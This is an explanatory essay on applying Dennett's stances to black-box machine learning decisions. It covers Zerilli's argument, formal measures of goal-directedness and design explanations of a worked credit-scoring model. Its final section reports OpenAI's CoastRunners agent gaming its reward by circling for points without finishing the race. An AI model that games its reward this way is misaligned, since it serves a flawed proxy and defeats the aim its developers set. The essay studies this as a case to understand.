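# Design explanations and intentional explanations of algorithmic behaviour, and when the intentional stance fails for black-box systems

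## Three ways to explain what a machine does

People explain the behaviour of algorithms in two main ways. They give a design explanation when they cite a system's purpose, training or internal workings, and an intentional explanation when they treat the system as an agent that acts on beliefs, goals or reasons. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, an engineer may point to the past loans used to train it, or to the arithmetic that turned the applicant's income and repayment history into a score. A loan officer may tell the applicant that the system considered her a poor risk because she had missed two payments.

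Philosophers disagree about whether the loan officer's kind of explanation is available when the software is a black box, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. The question matters in practice because people may want grounds to contest a decision that goes against them. John Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* lists parole hearings, medical diagnosis, credit and welfare entitlements among the areas where learning systems now supplement or replace human judgement.

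Much of the vocabulary comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he used a chess-playing computer to introduce three "stances", or strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

### One move, predicted three times

Suppose a player has left her queen where the program's knight can take it for nothing. She notices too late and wants to know what the program will do.

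She could take the physical stance and predict the computer's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of her keystroke through every circuit until the computer produced a move. Dennett grants that this would work in principle but calls it "pointless and herculean", since the number of relevant physical variables would overwhelm any calculator. In practice, people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. The laws of physics apply to a broken computer too, so physical predictions fail because of a shortage of data or time, not because of a malfunction.

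If she has the program in front of her, she can take the design stance and predict the machine's move by assuming that it works as designed. Say that the program gives each piece a number for its worth (9 for a queen, 3 for a bishop), works out the positions that each legal move could lead to, and picks the move with the best total. She follows the instructions by hand and finds that the machine will take the queen with its knight. She needs to know what each part is for, but nothing about silicon. She can also choose how finely to divide the parts. Dennett mentions strategy-generators and consequence-testers at one level, multipliers and dividers at another, and transistors and switches at a third. Following the instructions is laborious, and for the best programs it was already impractical in 1971. Dennett thought that even the designers of those programs could no longer view them from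 the design stance.

The intentional stance requires far less. The player treats the program as a rational agent that wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and she concludes that such an agent would take the queen. Zerilli describes the procedure for less obvious positions, using the version of the example in Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). The player lists the 20 or 30 legal moves, ranks them from wisest to most stupid, and expects the program to choose one of the top four. This prediction is less precise than one made by patiently reading the code, but it takes only a minute or two and doesn't require access to the code.

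So far the three predictions agree, but they can differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the programmer mistyped the queen's value as 1. The program then takes a bishop on the other side of the board instead of the queen. The player who reasoned about a rational opponent predicts the wrong move, while a reader of the code predicts the right one. Suppose instead that the code is correct but a failed memory cell leaves the first bit of the queen's value stuck at zero, changing it from 9 (1001 in binary) to 1 (0001). The program makes the same blunder, but this time the reader of the code is wrong as well. Only someone who had examined the hardware could have predicted it. According to Dennett, a design-stance prediction assumes that nothing has malfunctioned, and an intentional prediction also assumes that the design is the best one for the goal.

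The typing error shows that the word "design" is ambiguous. It can mean what the programmer meant or what the program file contains. Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) argue that Dennett's design stance has two readings, one that presupposes a designer with intentions and one that does not, and they propose replacing it with two stances. The difference seldom matters for a chess program, because the programmer can usually say what she meant, but it matters more for systems whose working rule nobody wrote.

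Intentional predictions can also fail when the machine works properly and is well designed. The player may not know what information the program has. In Dennett's example, he does not know whether the computer has been told that he cannot see four moves ahead and has a weakness for exchanging knights for bishops, both of which a rational opponent would exploit. Several moves may also be equally good given the program's goals and information. Or the player may be worse at chess than the machine, and so unable to work out the best move even though she knows that the program will probably find it.

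Dennett thought the same person could switch between stances, taking the intentional stance when competing against the machine, the design stance when improving it, and the physical stance when repairing it. In 1971 he claimed that ascribing beliefs to the computer yields predictions, not that the computer really has beliefs. A separate literature covers how good those predictions must be before the ascription explains anything.

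### Rules that nobody wrote

The chess computers of 1971 were hard to follow, but people had written the instructions they carried out. In machine learning, developers instead write a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose formula until it fits a set of examples, and the adjusted formula then produces the system's output.

Zerilli's discussion concerns supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer. The training set is a collection of pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*). If the task is to tell dogs from cats, *xᵢ* describes one animal and *yᵢ* is the label a person gave it, DOG or CAT. Training sets the formula's adjustable numbers, called weights. The procedure runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the label, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.

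In a neural network, the formula consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function *f*, which might, for instance, turn every negative total into zero. With 80 inputs, one unit in the first layer computes

*h* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈₀*x*₈₀ + *b*)

where *b* is one more number that training sets. Zerilli describes a network of roughly this shape, from a doctoral thesis by Turgut Ozkan, that sorts offenders by whether they are likely to reoffend. It takes in 80 facts about a person and has three inner layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, that makes 800 + 400 + 160 = 1,360 weights, before counting those that lead to the output. By current standards this is tiny.

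A feature is a quantity that a model computes from its input and uses to reach its output. Engineers also use the word for the inputs themselves, such as age at first arrest. People chose the 80 inputs and can say what each one means, but training determined what the 10 units of the first inner layer compute. A unit may compute a blend of age, offence type and prior arrests that has no name.

In this sense, nobody wrote the network's rule. The developers chose the examples, the number of layers, the measure of error and the procedure for reducing it, but they could not show a prisoner the line of code that made him a high risk, because no such line exists. Whatever generalisations the network relies on are spread across its weights, and each weight affects many different cases. A developer who learns that a trained network treats some group unfairly therefore has no single number to correct,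 as the chess programmer had with her mistyped 1, and will more likely change the examples and train the network again.

### Three grades of access

Zerilli sorts systems by how much of their working a person can follow, and his classification has three grades.

A system is tractable if its operations form a closed set of computable steps. Every technical system meets this standard. Even a deep network does, since anyone with the file can list each weight and reproduce each sum. Zerilli borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for this kind of openness, which makes the whole calculation visible but does not explain the function of any part.

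A system is intelligible if a trained person can inspect it piece by piece and make sense of the pieces, even though the whole is too big to hold in mind. In a rule list several hundred lines long, for example, anyone can read the condition on each line, but it is hard to keep track of them all.

A system is fathomable if a person can take it in all at once. Given the inputs and the model's parameters, she can work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. A simple linear regression is fathomable. If a risk score were twice the number of prior arrests minus a tenth of the person's age, a prisoner could check his own score by hand and see how much lower it would have been with one fewer arrest.

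Deep networks reach only the lowest grade. They are tractable but neither intelligible nor fathomable. Size is part of the reason, but a reader would learn very little even from Ozkan's 1,360 weights, which would fit on a few sheets of paper. The greater obstacle is that the effect of one input depends on the values of many others, so no weight has a meaning by itself. Zerilli attributes this to non-linearity, but that can't be quite the right dividing line, since he also counts random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote on the answer) as intelligible, and those are not linear either. In random forests, as in long rule lists, each small piece is a readable condition. Zerilli puts human beings in the same class as deep networks, and his later argument relies heavily on this.

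### What an explanation is for

People want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one can be useless for another. Three purposes recur in this debate: predicting what a system will do, understanding why it does it, and judging whether a particular decision was justified.

Someone can predict a machine's behaviour without understanding it. If the chess program uses no random numbers, a player who runs an exact copy on a second computer can foresee every move and still learn nothing about why the program chooses one move over another. Zerilli makes the same point about simulation in general, and concludes that predictive power alone does not explain an action.

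Judging, by contrast, requires knowing the standards of the field, such as what counts as competent chess, fair sentencing or prudent lending, and may require little knowledge of the mechanism. A strong player who is told that the program moved its knight because that move ranked highest once the risks and gains were counted can say whether the move was sound without having seen how the program ranked the moves. Conversely, an engineer who has traced every step by which a parole tool arrived at "high risk" has not yet shown that the score rests on grounds a parole board may lawfully use.

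The purposes are connected, though, and Zerilli treats prediction as a check on the other two. If someone says that a decision rested on certain factors, an observer should be able to use those factors to predict the same outcome if the case were run again. If the prediction fails, those factors probably did not produce the decision. The check is partial, because a factor that merely correlates with the real cause in most of the data would also pass.

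Zerilli says explicitly that his claims are about judging. He accepts that people need design explanations to prevent malfunctions, improve performance and understand a system in general. The objection that intentional explanations don't help people repair a system therefore doesn't refute his main claim, unless the fault is also relevant to whether a decision was justified.

### The dispute in outline

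Dennett introduced the stances in a 1971 article, and in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* he considered what kind of fact a belief is. The book's chapter *True Believers* contrasts realism, which holds that having a belief is an objective inner matter, like having a virus, with interpretationism, which holds that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style. Dennett's own view borrows from both. The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes him as saying that belief is perfectly objective but can be discerned only by someone who adopts a certain predictive strategy.

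Three decades later, researchers brought the stances into the debate over automated decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued that since people justify their decisions by giving reasons, explanations of algorithmic decisions should take the same form. They also argued that a double standard of transparency, which demands more explanation of algorithms than of human decision makers, is hardly justified. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that the double standard is sometimes right, because some algorithmic decisions call for a design explanation and the intentional stance does not apply at all to what they call proper black boxes, systems whose "reasons" nobody can access.

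Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions*, also from 2022, defends a more qualified thesis than the 2019 article. It argues that, in many cases, an explanation that has the form of a belief-and-desire explanation is enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it reliably tracks what the system does. The explanation can be incomplete and need not match the system's internal computation. The paper is not a reply to Günther and Kasirzadeh, and its accepted manuscript does not cite them.

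## When attributing beliefs and goals counts as an explanation

The dispute about proper black boxes presupposes a test for when the intentional stance applies to a system. We can talk usefully about the beliefs and desires of almost anything, so the usefulness of such talk can't be the test. An electrician who worked out how to protect Dennett's underground water pump from lightning told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. The advice was sound, but few people would conclude from it that lightning wants anything.

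### Dennett's conditions

Dennett's writings contain three conditions on attributing beliefs and desires, concerning rationality, predictive success, and what the attribution adds to what people could predict without it.

The rationality condition is the assumption that the chess player made about her opponent. In *True Believers*, Dennett turns it into working rules. The predictor attributes to the system the beliefs it ought to have, which are mostly truths relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The predictor also attributes the desires it ought to have, which for people begin with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard as the evidence requires. False beliefs need a special explanation, which itself consists mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there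 is a snake on the next barstool also has the true beliefs that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. When someone deceives herself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, the rules don't yield a stable answer, and Dennett thinks that in such cases there is no fact about exactly what she believes.

The predictions must also succeed across a wide range of behaviour. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy. He doesn't require precision. Nobody can predict a trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech, but an observer may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions against his party. If the US secretary of state made the unprecedented announcement that he was a paid KGB agent, people could still predict dozens of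 consequences, from the cabinet meeting to readers' letters about the newspaper editorials.

Finally, the attribution must give the predictor predictive power that she would not otherwise have. Dennett introduces this requirement to rule out objects such as a lectern, which we can predict will stay put without attributing beliefs or goals to it.

### The lectern, the thermostat and the Martians

Dennett does not count a lectern as having beliefs and desires, even though attributing them to it can predict its behaviour correctly. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern always has. Dennett rejects the attribution because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose the belief and desire to fit.

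*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that any system that takes in signals and produces actions step by step can, like the lectern, be interpreted as an agent. To do this, a theorist imagines an environment that the system "believes" it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour makes success as likely as possible in that environment. Some permissible interpretations are trivial. For example, if success comes whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal. But for any deterministic system, there is also an interpretation that only its own behaviour satisfies. An observer therefore learns nothing from the fact that a system acts as some rational agent would, so the other two conditions must distinguish systems with beliefs from objects such as lecterns.

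A thermostat is a harder case. Someone with no mechanical aptitude may find it handy to think that the thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, but an engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing from this. Dennett is willing to grant the device about half a dozen beliefs, but he points out that they have little content. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other inputs and outputs, so nothing in it makes its states concern temperature in particular. He then imagines adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without reorganising it, and makes it more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.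 *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his conclusion that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into a believer.

By this standard, the network that classifies offenders using 80 facts about each is closer to the plain thermostat than to the improved one, because it would still produce risk scores if someone fed it 80 measurements of a jet engine, scaled to the same ranges.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection involving Martians far more intelligent than humans. Suppose they could predict everything people do from the motions of particles, including the Dow Jones index's closing figure several days ahead. Neither the intentional stance nor the design stance would help them predict anything more. If a system counts as a believer only when the intentional stance gives the observer extra predictive power, then people are not believers from the Martians' point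 of view, just as the thermostat is not one from the engineer's.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but if they didn't see that many other movements, by many other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they would have overlooked a real regularity. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. The Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss home within the hour. She tells him to drive carefully and pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by tracking an extraordinary number of physical interactions, including a near-collision five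 miles from the house, and the Earthling's success would look to him like magic.

Given this reply, the demand for extra predictive power must mean that the intentional description captures a regularity that the physical description, however accurate, leaves out. It can no longer mean that the intentional description supplies predictive power a particular observer happens to lack, because the Martian lacks none. Dennett needed an account of what such a regularity is, and he gave one ten years later.

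### Patterns as compression

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates what a pattern is with a frame of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. A program then adds noise by flipping some of the dots at random. One way to send the frame exactly to someone else is to report every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. This list, called the bit map, works for any frame. Another way is to send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. If the second message is shorter, the frame contains a pattern. On this definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

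Ten bits can identify any one of 900 dots, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With 1 per cent noise there are about nine exceptions, so listing them takes 90 bits. If the rule for the bars takes another 50, the message is 140 bits long instead of 900. With 10 per cent noise the list alone would take 900 bits, so the message would be no shorter than the bit map. A better code for the noise would make it shorter again, since the shortest possible average length for encoding the noise is about 422 bits at 10 per cent and 730 bits at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent no code is shorter than the bit map on average, and the bars have disappeared even though the same program printed the frame.

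On Dennett's account, beliefs and desires compress behaviour in the same way. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes at him, but it is hopeless to try to predict this by tracing the photons from the brick to his eye and the signals from his optic nerve to his muscles. Dennett also describes a computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. The computer might need about 10¹³ cells. If it were playing chess, an observer who knew it was playing chess could work out the likely next move in her head, while one who didn't would have to compute trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The second observer has complete access to the mechanism but still lacks the most useful description of what it is doing.

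The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder on each prediction. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of them has found the real pattern. If this is right, an intentional explanation of a system's decision need not compete with a design explanation of its internal workings, though the intentional explanation may be shorter and more often wrong in detail.

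Compression alone doesn't rule out attributing goals to a lectern. "It never moves" and "it wants to stay where it is" are both much shorter than a bit map of the lectern's history. To exclude the lectern, one has to compare the intentional description with the best rival description, not only with the raw data. Attempts to make Dennett's test exact differ on whether they require this comparison.

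### Borrowed meaning, stored answers and inner sentences

John Searle objected that success at prediction has nothing to do with having a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them, just as the words in a book mean something only because people use them to mean it. Philosophers call this derived intentionality and contrast it with original intentionality, which Searle thought people have because of the causal powers of their brains. He also argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that attributes beliefs to both is no longer a theory of the mind.

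Dennett replied in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) with the example of a vending machine built to accept American quarters. If the machine is moved to Panama, the local quarter-balboa coin sets off the same internal state. Accepting that coin would be a mistake in the United States but is correct in Panama once the machine's owners have chosen it for the job, so the content of its state depends on its function. Dennett argues that the same is true of people, whose brains got their functions from natural selection, and that human intentionality is therefore derived as well. Searle's sympathisers see this as a reason to reject Dennett's premises. But derived meaning may be enough to explain an algorithm's decisions. The balance in an accounting file has only the meaning that accountants give it, and it can still explain why a bank returned a cheque. Searle's point remains a useful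 caution, because when someone says that a tool "considers" a prisoner dangerous, part of the content comes from the people who named its output "high risk".

Ned Block raised a different objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, two systems can behave identically while only one of them thinks, so no test of behaviour is sufficient to show that a system thinks.

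Dennett's answer was that nobody could build the table. Suppose a judge could choose among 10,000 sensible remarks at each turn. After 20 turns there would be 10⁸⁰ possible conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block replied that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. That seems fair as a point about what the word "intelligence" means, but it is a much weaker objection to using the intentional stance on machines that exist. Dennett says that his criterion, though it looks shallow, puts "a severe constraint" on what can be inside a believer, because a system of finite size has to produce appropriate behaviour in situations that nobody listed in advance. The constraint weakens when the range of situations is narrow. A stored table could play perfect noughts and crosses, and a credit model that was only ever used on a few thousand kinds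 of applicant could be little more than a table too. The reply to Block depends on requiring voluminous prediction, so this requirement can't be relaxed for simple systems.

Jerry Fodor accepted that people predict one another very well by attributing beliefs. He explained this success by proposing that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". On this view, the pattern that observers see imperfectly in behaviour must exist in a cleaner form in the brain, and errors of performance and observation obscure it. If nothing in the brain matched the pattern, beliefs would not be real. Dennett's program makes the printed bars in a similar way, by first producing perfect bars and then adding noise.

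Dennett thinks that order in behaviour can also come from the combined effect of many small processes, none of which resembles that order, that selection has shaped because the result is useful. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in a bird represents those principles. In the last pages of *True Believers*, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, he separates two empirical claims. The first, which he regards as proven, is that the intentional stance picks out an objective pattern in the world. The second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces the one in the world, and a person can doubt this without doubting the first claim.

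The disagreement affects what a person can learn from an intentional explanation. A bank's system turned down the applicant, supposedly because it considered her a poor risk after two missed payments. On Dennett's view, the bank can support this explanation without looking inside the system, by showing that its decisions across many applicants vary with missed payments as a prudent lender's would. On Fodor's view, such evidence is only suggestive until someone finds a state inside the system that represents risk and caused the refusal. Dennett's standard is enough for prediction, but less clearly enough for finding out what produced this refusal, because a pattern that holds in most cases may not hold in hers.

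### A description as an agent against a description as a device

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal test with a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of description against each other. A device description maps what a system has just met directly to what it does next. An agent description gives the system a goal and says that it mostly takes the best available action towards it. Each kind covers many specific hypotheses, and averaging over them yields the probability of the observed behaviour under that kind of description. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

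*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the behaviour on the agent description and *M*_d its probability on the device description.

The test used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle can move in four directions. If the triangle is a device, it reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of reactions. If it is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the four balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description.

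| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A difference of 6.85, as in the magenta case, means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent description. The test doesn't require perfect rationality. The triangle's detour to the blue balloon took nearly twice as long as necessary, but the odds are still about 98,000 to 1, because reaching a distant target through walls is hard to do by reflex.

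The method has to choose between its two descriptions even when neither is any good, as the random case shows. Orseau and colleagues report a probability of 0.92 that the random mover is a device, but guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description. They note in a footnote that the method also leaves out the design stance, so a better score for the agent description does not show that it would beat an account of how the system was built to work.

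Orseau and colleagues' informal examples bear more directly on learned systems. They suggest that a thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, falls clearly on the agent side. It plays at a high level even without searching through future moves, and a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of weights that look arbitrary, while "it wants to win" is very short. The same weights that make the mechanical description so long also make the network a black box. However, Orseau and colleagues did not run the calculation for AlphaGo, and Go is a favourable case because everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

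One theoretical result in the paper concerns an observer who, like the Martian, has unlimited time to compute, and who weighs descriptions only by their length. For this observer, a device description can include a general program that works out what any given agent would do, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observation lasts. The gap can grow beyond that only if slow computations count against a description. In this formal setting, too, the usefulness of the intentional stance depends partly on the observer's limits.

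### Scoring a goal against chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a system's goal-directedness towards a goal as how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is optimising for that goal. They express the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Since an agent may pursue a goal without being good at it, they consider every level of success possible in the situation. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid extra assumptions. The score is the accuracy of the most predictive of these policies minus the accuracy of random guessing.

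Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single choice like this, the policies to consider all have the form

*p*(towards the cheese) = *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β)

where β measures how strongly the mouse follows its goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect pursuit.

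Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β makes the formula equal 0.8, which requires *e*^2β = 4 and so β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

For random guessing, the figure is ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average is ln 1 = 0. Its score is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the highest possible with two actions.

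These numbers are savings over the bit map, a full report of the mouse's moves that uses one bit per move. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese saves the entire bit for the perfect mouse and 0.28 of a bit for the one that errs a fifth of the time. The score also measures the evidence for that hypothesis. After ten moves, the observer would expect odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis over chance for the perfect mouse, but only about 7 to 1 for the other.

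A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They note that anyone who prefers to call such a mouse negatively goal-directed could add a minus sign to its score.

The more serious difficulty is that the score uses random guessing as its baseline, which is about the weakest rival there is. Dennett asks whether the intentional stance gives predictive power that is not available otherwise. The rule "go left if the cheese is on the left, otherwise go right" predicts the perfect mouse exactly as well as the hypothesis that it wants cheese, yet the mouse's score stays at 0.69. Even the lectern can outscore the perfect mouse. Suppose a modeller lists three things the lectern might do (stay, slide left, slide right), takes its position as the outcome,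 and assumes that it wants to be where it is. Because it always stays, it scores ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The paper proves that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, but sliding would change the lectern's position, so that theorem doesn't exclude it.

They point out that every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the choice of utility functions is free enough. This is why they measure goals over outcomes, and why, as they say, scoring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little. Their method therefore makes Dennett's demand for predictive success precise but leaves his demand for extra predictive power largely unmet. Orseau and colleagues include a rival hypothesis, the device, but have no check against chance. A researcher could use both comparisons, and Dennett's conditions seem to require both.

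### What the missing cheese proves

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. In one of several examples that alter the mouse's world, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as searching. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, since any agent would count as directed towards anything beyond its influence. But every behaviour here scores zero, as the theorem about goals that a system cannot affect requires. Rajcic and Søgaard respond in a footnote that zero is then also the maximum, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is correct, and a measure of evidence should give this result when there is no evidence.

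They first replace the mouse with a cheese-craving stone, which can't move, and acknowledge that this doesn't challenge MacDermott and colleagues. It leads up to a second example, in which a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. This example has more force, because whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how the modeller divides up outcomes, and the formalism doesn't dictate the division. With two mice that each watch the other, the usual causal diagram acquires loops, and the computation needed by methods that can handle them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical limit, and the authors grant that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

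Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise attempts to find goals inside a system, which come closer to what Fodor wanted. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) call a policy goal-directed if it is much more likely to arise from solving for a randomly chosen reward than from choosing actions at random. In a stricter version, the policy must be more likely to arise from rewards confined to a few situations than from rewards spread over many. They trained classifiers to recognise the difference, including one that used a language model's internal activations. Rajcic and Søgaard object that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera's approach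 than it seems, because they used activations rather than raw weights, and classifiers that fail on weights may still work on activations.

Their best argument concerns how finely an observer specifies a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or cheese now, or relief from hunger. In the simple grid, all of these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar problem in their own experiments. When they made a grid task easier by enlarging the target area, the score for the official goal fell because many policies now did well at it. A search over other possible goals still found a high score, because the best policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so behaved as if those were its only goal. They also prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least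 as high for that variable as for the outcome. Behaviour in one environment may therefore not be enough to distinguish a means from an end.

Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a score describes only the fit between a system and the model someone has chosen for it. Dennett could agree with nearly all of this and still call belief objective, since he expects two rival interpretations to do equally well sometimes. Once the modeller has fixed the environment, the outcomes and the rival hypotheses, the score is no more subjective than any other measurement. The argument does establish that "it wants cheese" is an incomplete explanation until someone says which other goals it excludes, and that observation in a single setting often can't exclude many. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a mouse that finds cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If all the cheese is yellow, watching the mouse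 can't distinguish the two goals, so the experimenter has to put white cheese on one side of the grid and yellow soap on the other.

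## What a design explanation can say about a system that was trained

If a programmer had built the mouse, an observer could ask the programmer what it looks for instead of testing it with white cheese and yellow soap. For a trained system, the answer may differ depending on whether it is based on the makers' purpose, the training history or the finished weights. People call all three kinds of answer design explanations.

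### Purpose, training and mechanism

An explanation by purpose cites what a system's makers wanted it for. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, use "design explanation" in this sense. They compare an algorithm to a chair, which has its particular legs because its maker wanted it to be stable. They contrast such explanations with accounts of an algorithm's "core mechanics". An explanation by training cites the examples, the measure of error or reward, and the procedure that adjusted the weights. An explanation by mechanism cites what the parts of the finished system compute from a given input.

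Suppose the bank that refused a loan to an applicant with two missed payments wanted to lend to people who would pay it back, so it ordered a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20 per cent. This is the explanation by purpose, and it covers why the model estimates risk and why the bank refuses people with high estimates.

The explanation by training starts with 50,000 of the bank's past loans. The developers labelled a loan DEFAULT if the borrower went 90 days without paying, and the training procedure adjusted the weights until the model's estimates fitted these labels. Borrowers who had both missed payments and moved house were especially likely to default, partly because the bank's reminders went to their old addresses. Any procedure that reduces error on these loans will tend to raise the estimate for such people.

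The explanation by mechanism is arithmetic. With the applicant's other details fixed, one inner unit computes

*h* = max(0, *m* + 2*r* − 2)

where *m* is the number of payments she missed in the past year and *r* is 1 if she moved house in that year and 0 if she didn't. The output is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − 1.2*h*))

She missed two payments and moved, so *h* is 2 and *p* is about 35 per cent. If she had stayed at her old address or never missed a payment, *h* would have been 0 and *p* about 5 per cent. The loan officer's explanation, that the system considered her a poor risk because of the missed payments, leaves out her move, which contributed just as much to the refusal.

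The bank's purpose differs from what the model was trained to do because the bank could not put "people who will pay us back" into a formula. It used a recorded stand-in that also counts people who never got the letter, and the records cover only applicants whom earlier loan officers had accepted. Training does not fully determine the mechanism, because many settings of the weights can fit the same loans about equally well. A second run from different random starting weights might produce a unit that responds to the number of addresses an applicant has had in five years, and that model would treat some new applicants differently.

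We also can't infer a system's purpose from its mechanism. We can't tell from the formula whether the bank meant to penalise people who move. Loi and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a loan decision would have gone the other way if the applicant were of a different race. That looks like discrimination, but the developers may have included race to make the model's errors fairer between groups.

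### The boat that circled for points

In reinforcement learning, after each output, the system receives a number called the reward rather than the right answer. Training favours outputs that lead to more reward. Engineers call any such system an agent, whether or not it has goals.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, hitting the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, it scored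 on average 20 per cent more than human players.

OpenAI's purpose doesn't explain the boat's behaviour, because an agent meant to win races would be expected to stay on the course. The boat's training does explain why it circled. It was rewarded for hitting targets, and circling earned more reward than finishing the race could.

DeepMind (2020) describes the mistake in general terms. Developers often add a shaping reward, which the agent receives for steps towards the final outcome. Such a reward can change which strategy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning roughly that the agent gains reward for progress and loses the same amount if that progress is undone. Under a potential-based reward, a boat that returned to its starting point would have gained nothing, but CoastRunners gave points for every target on every lap. DeepMind writes as if someone had given the agent this reward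 to help it learn, but according to OpenAI it was the game's score.

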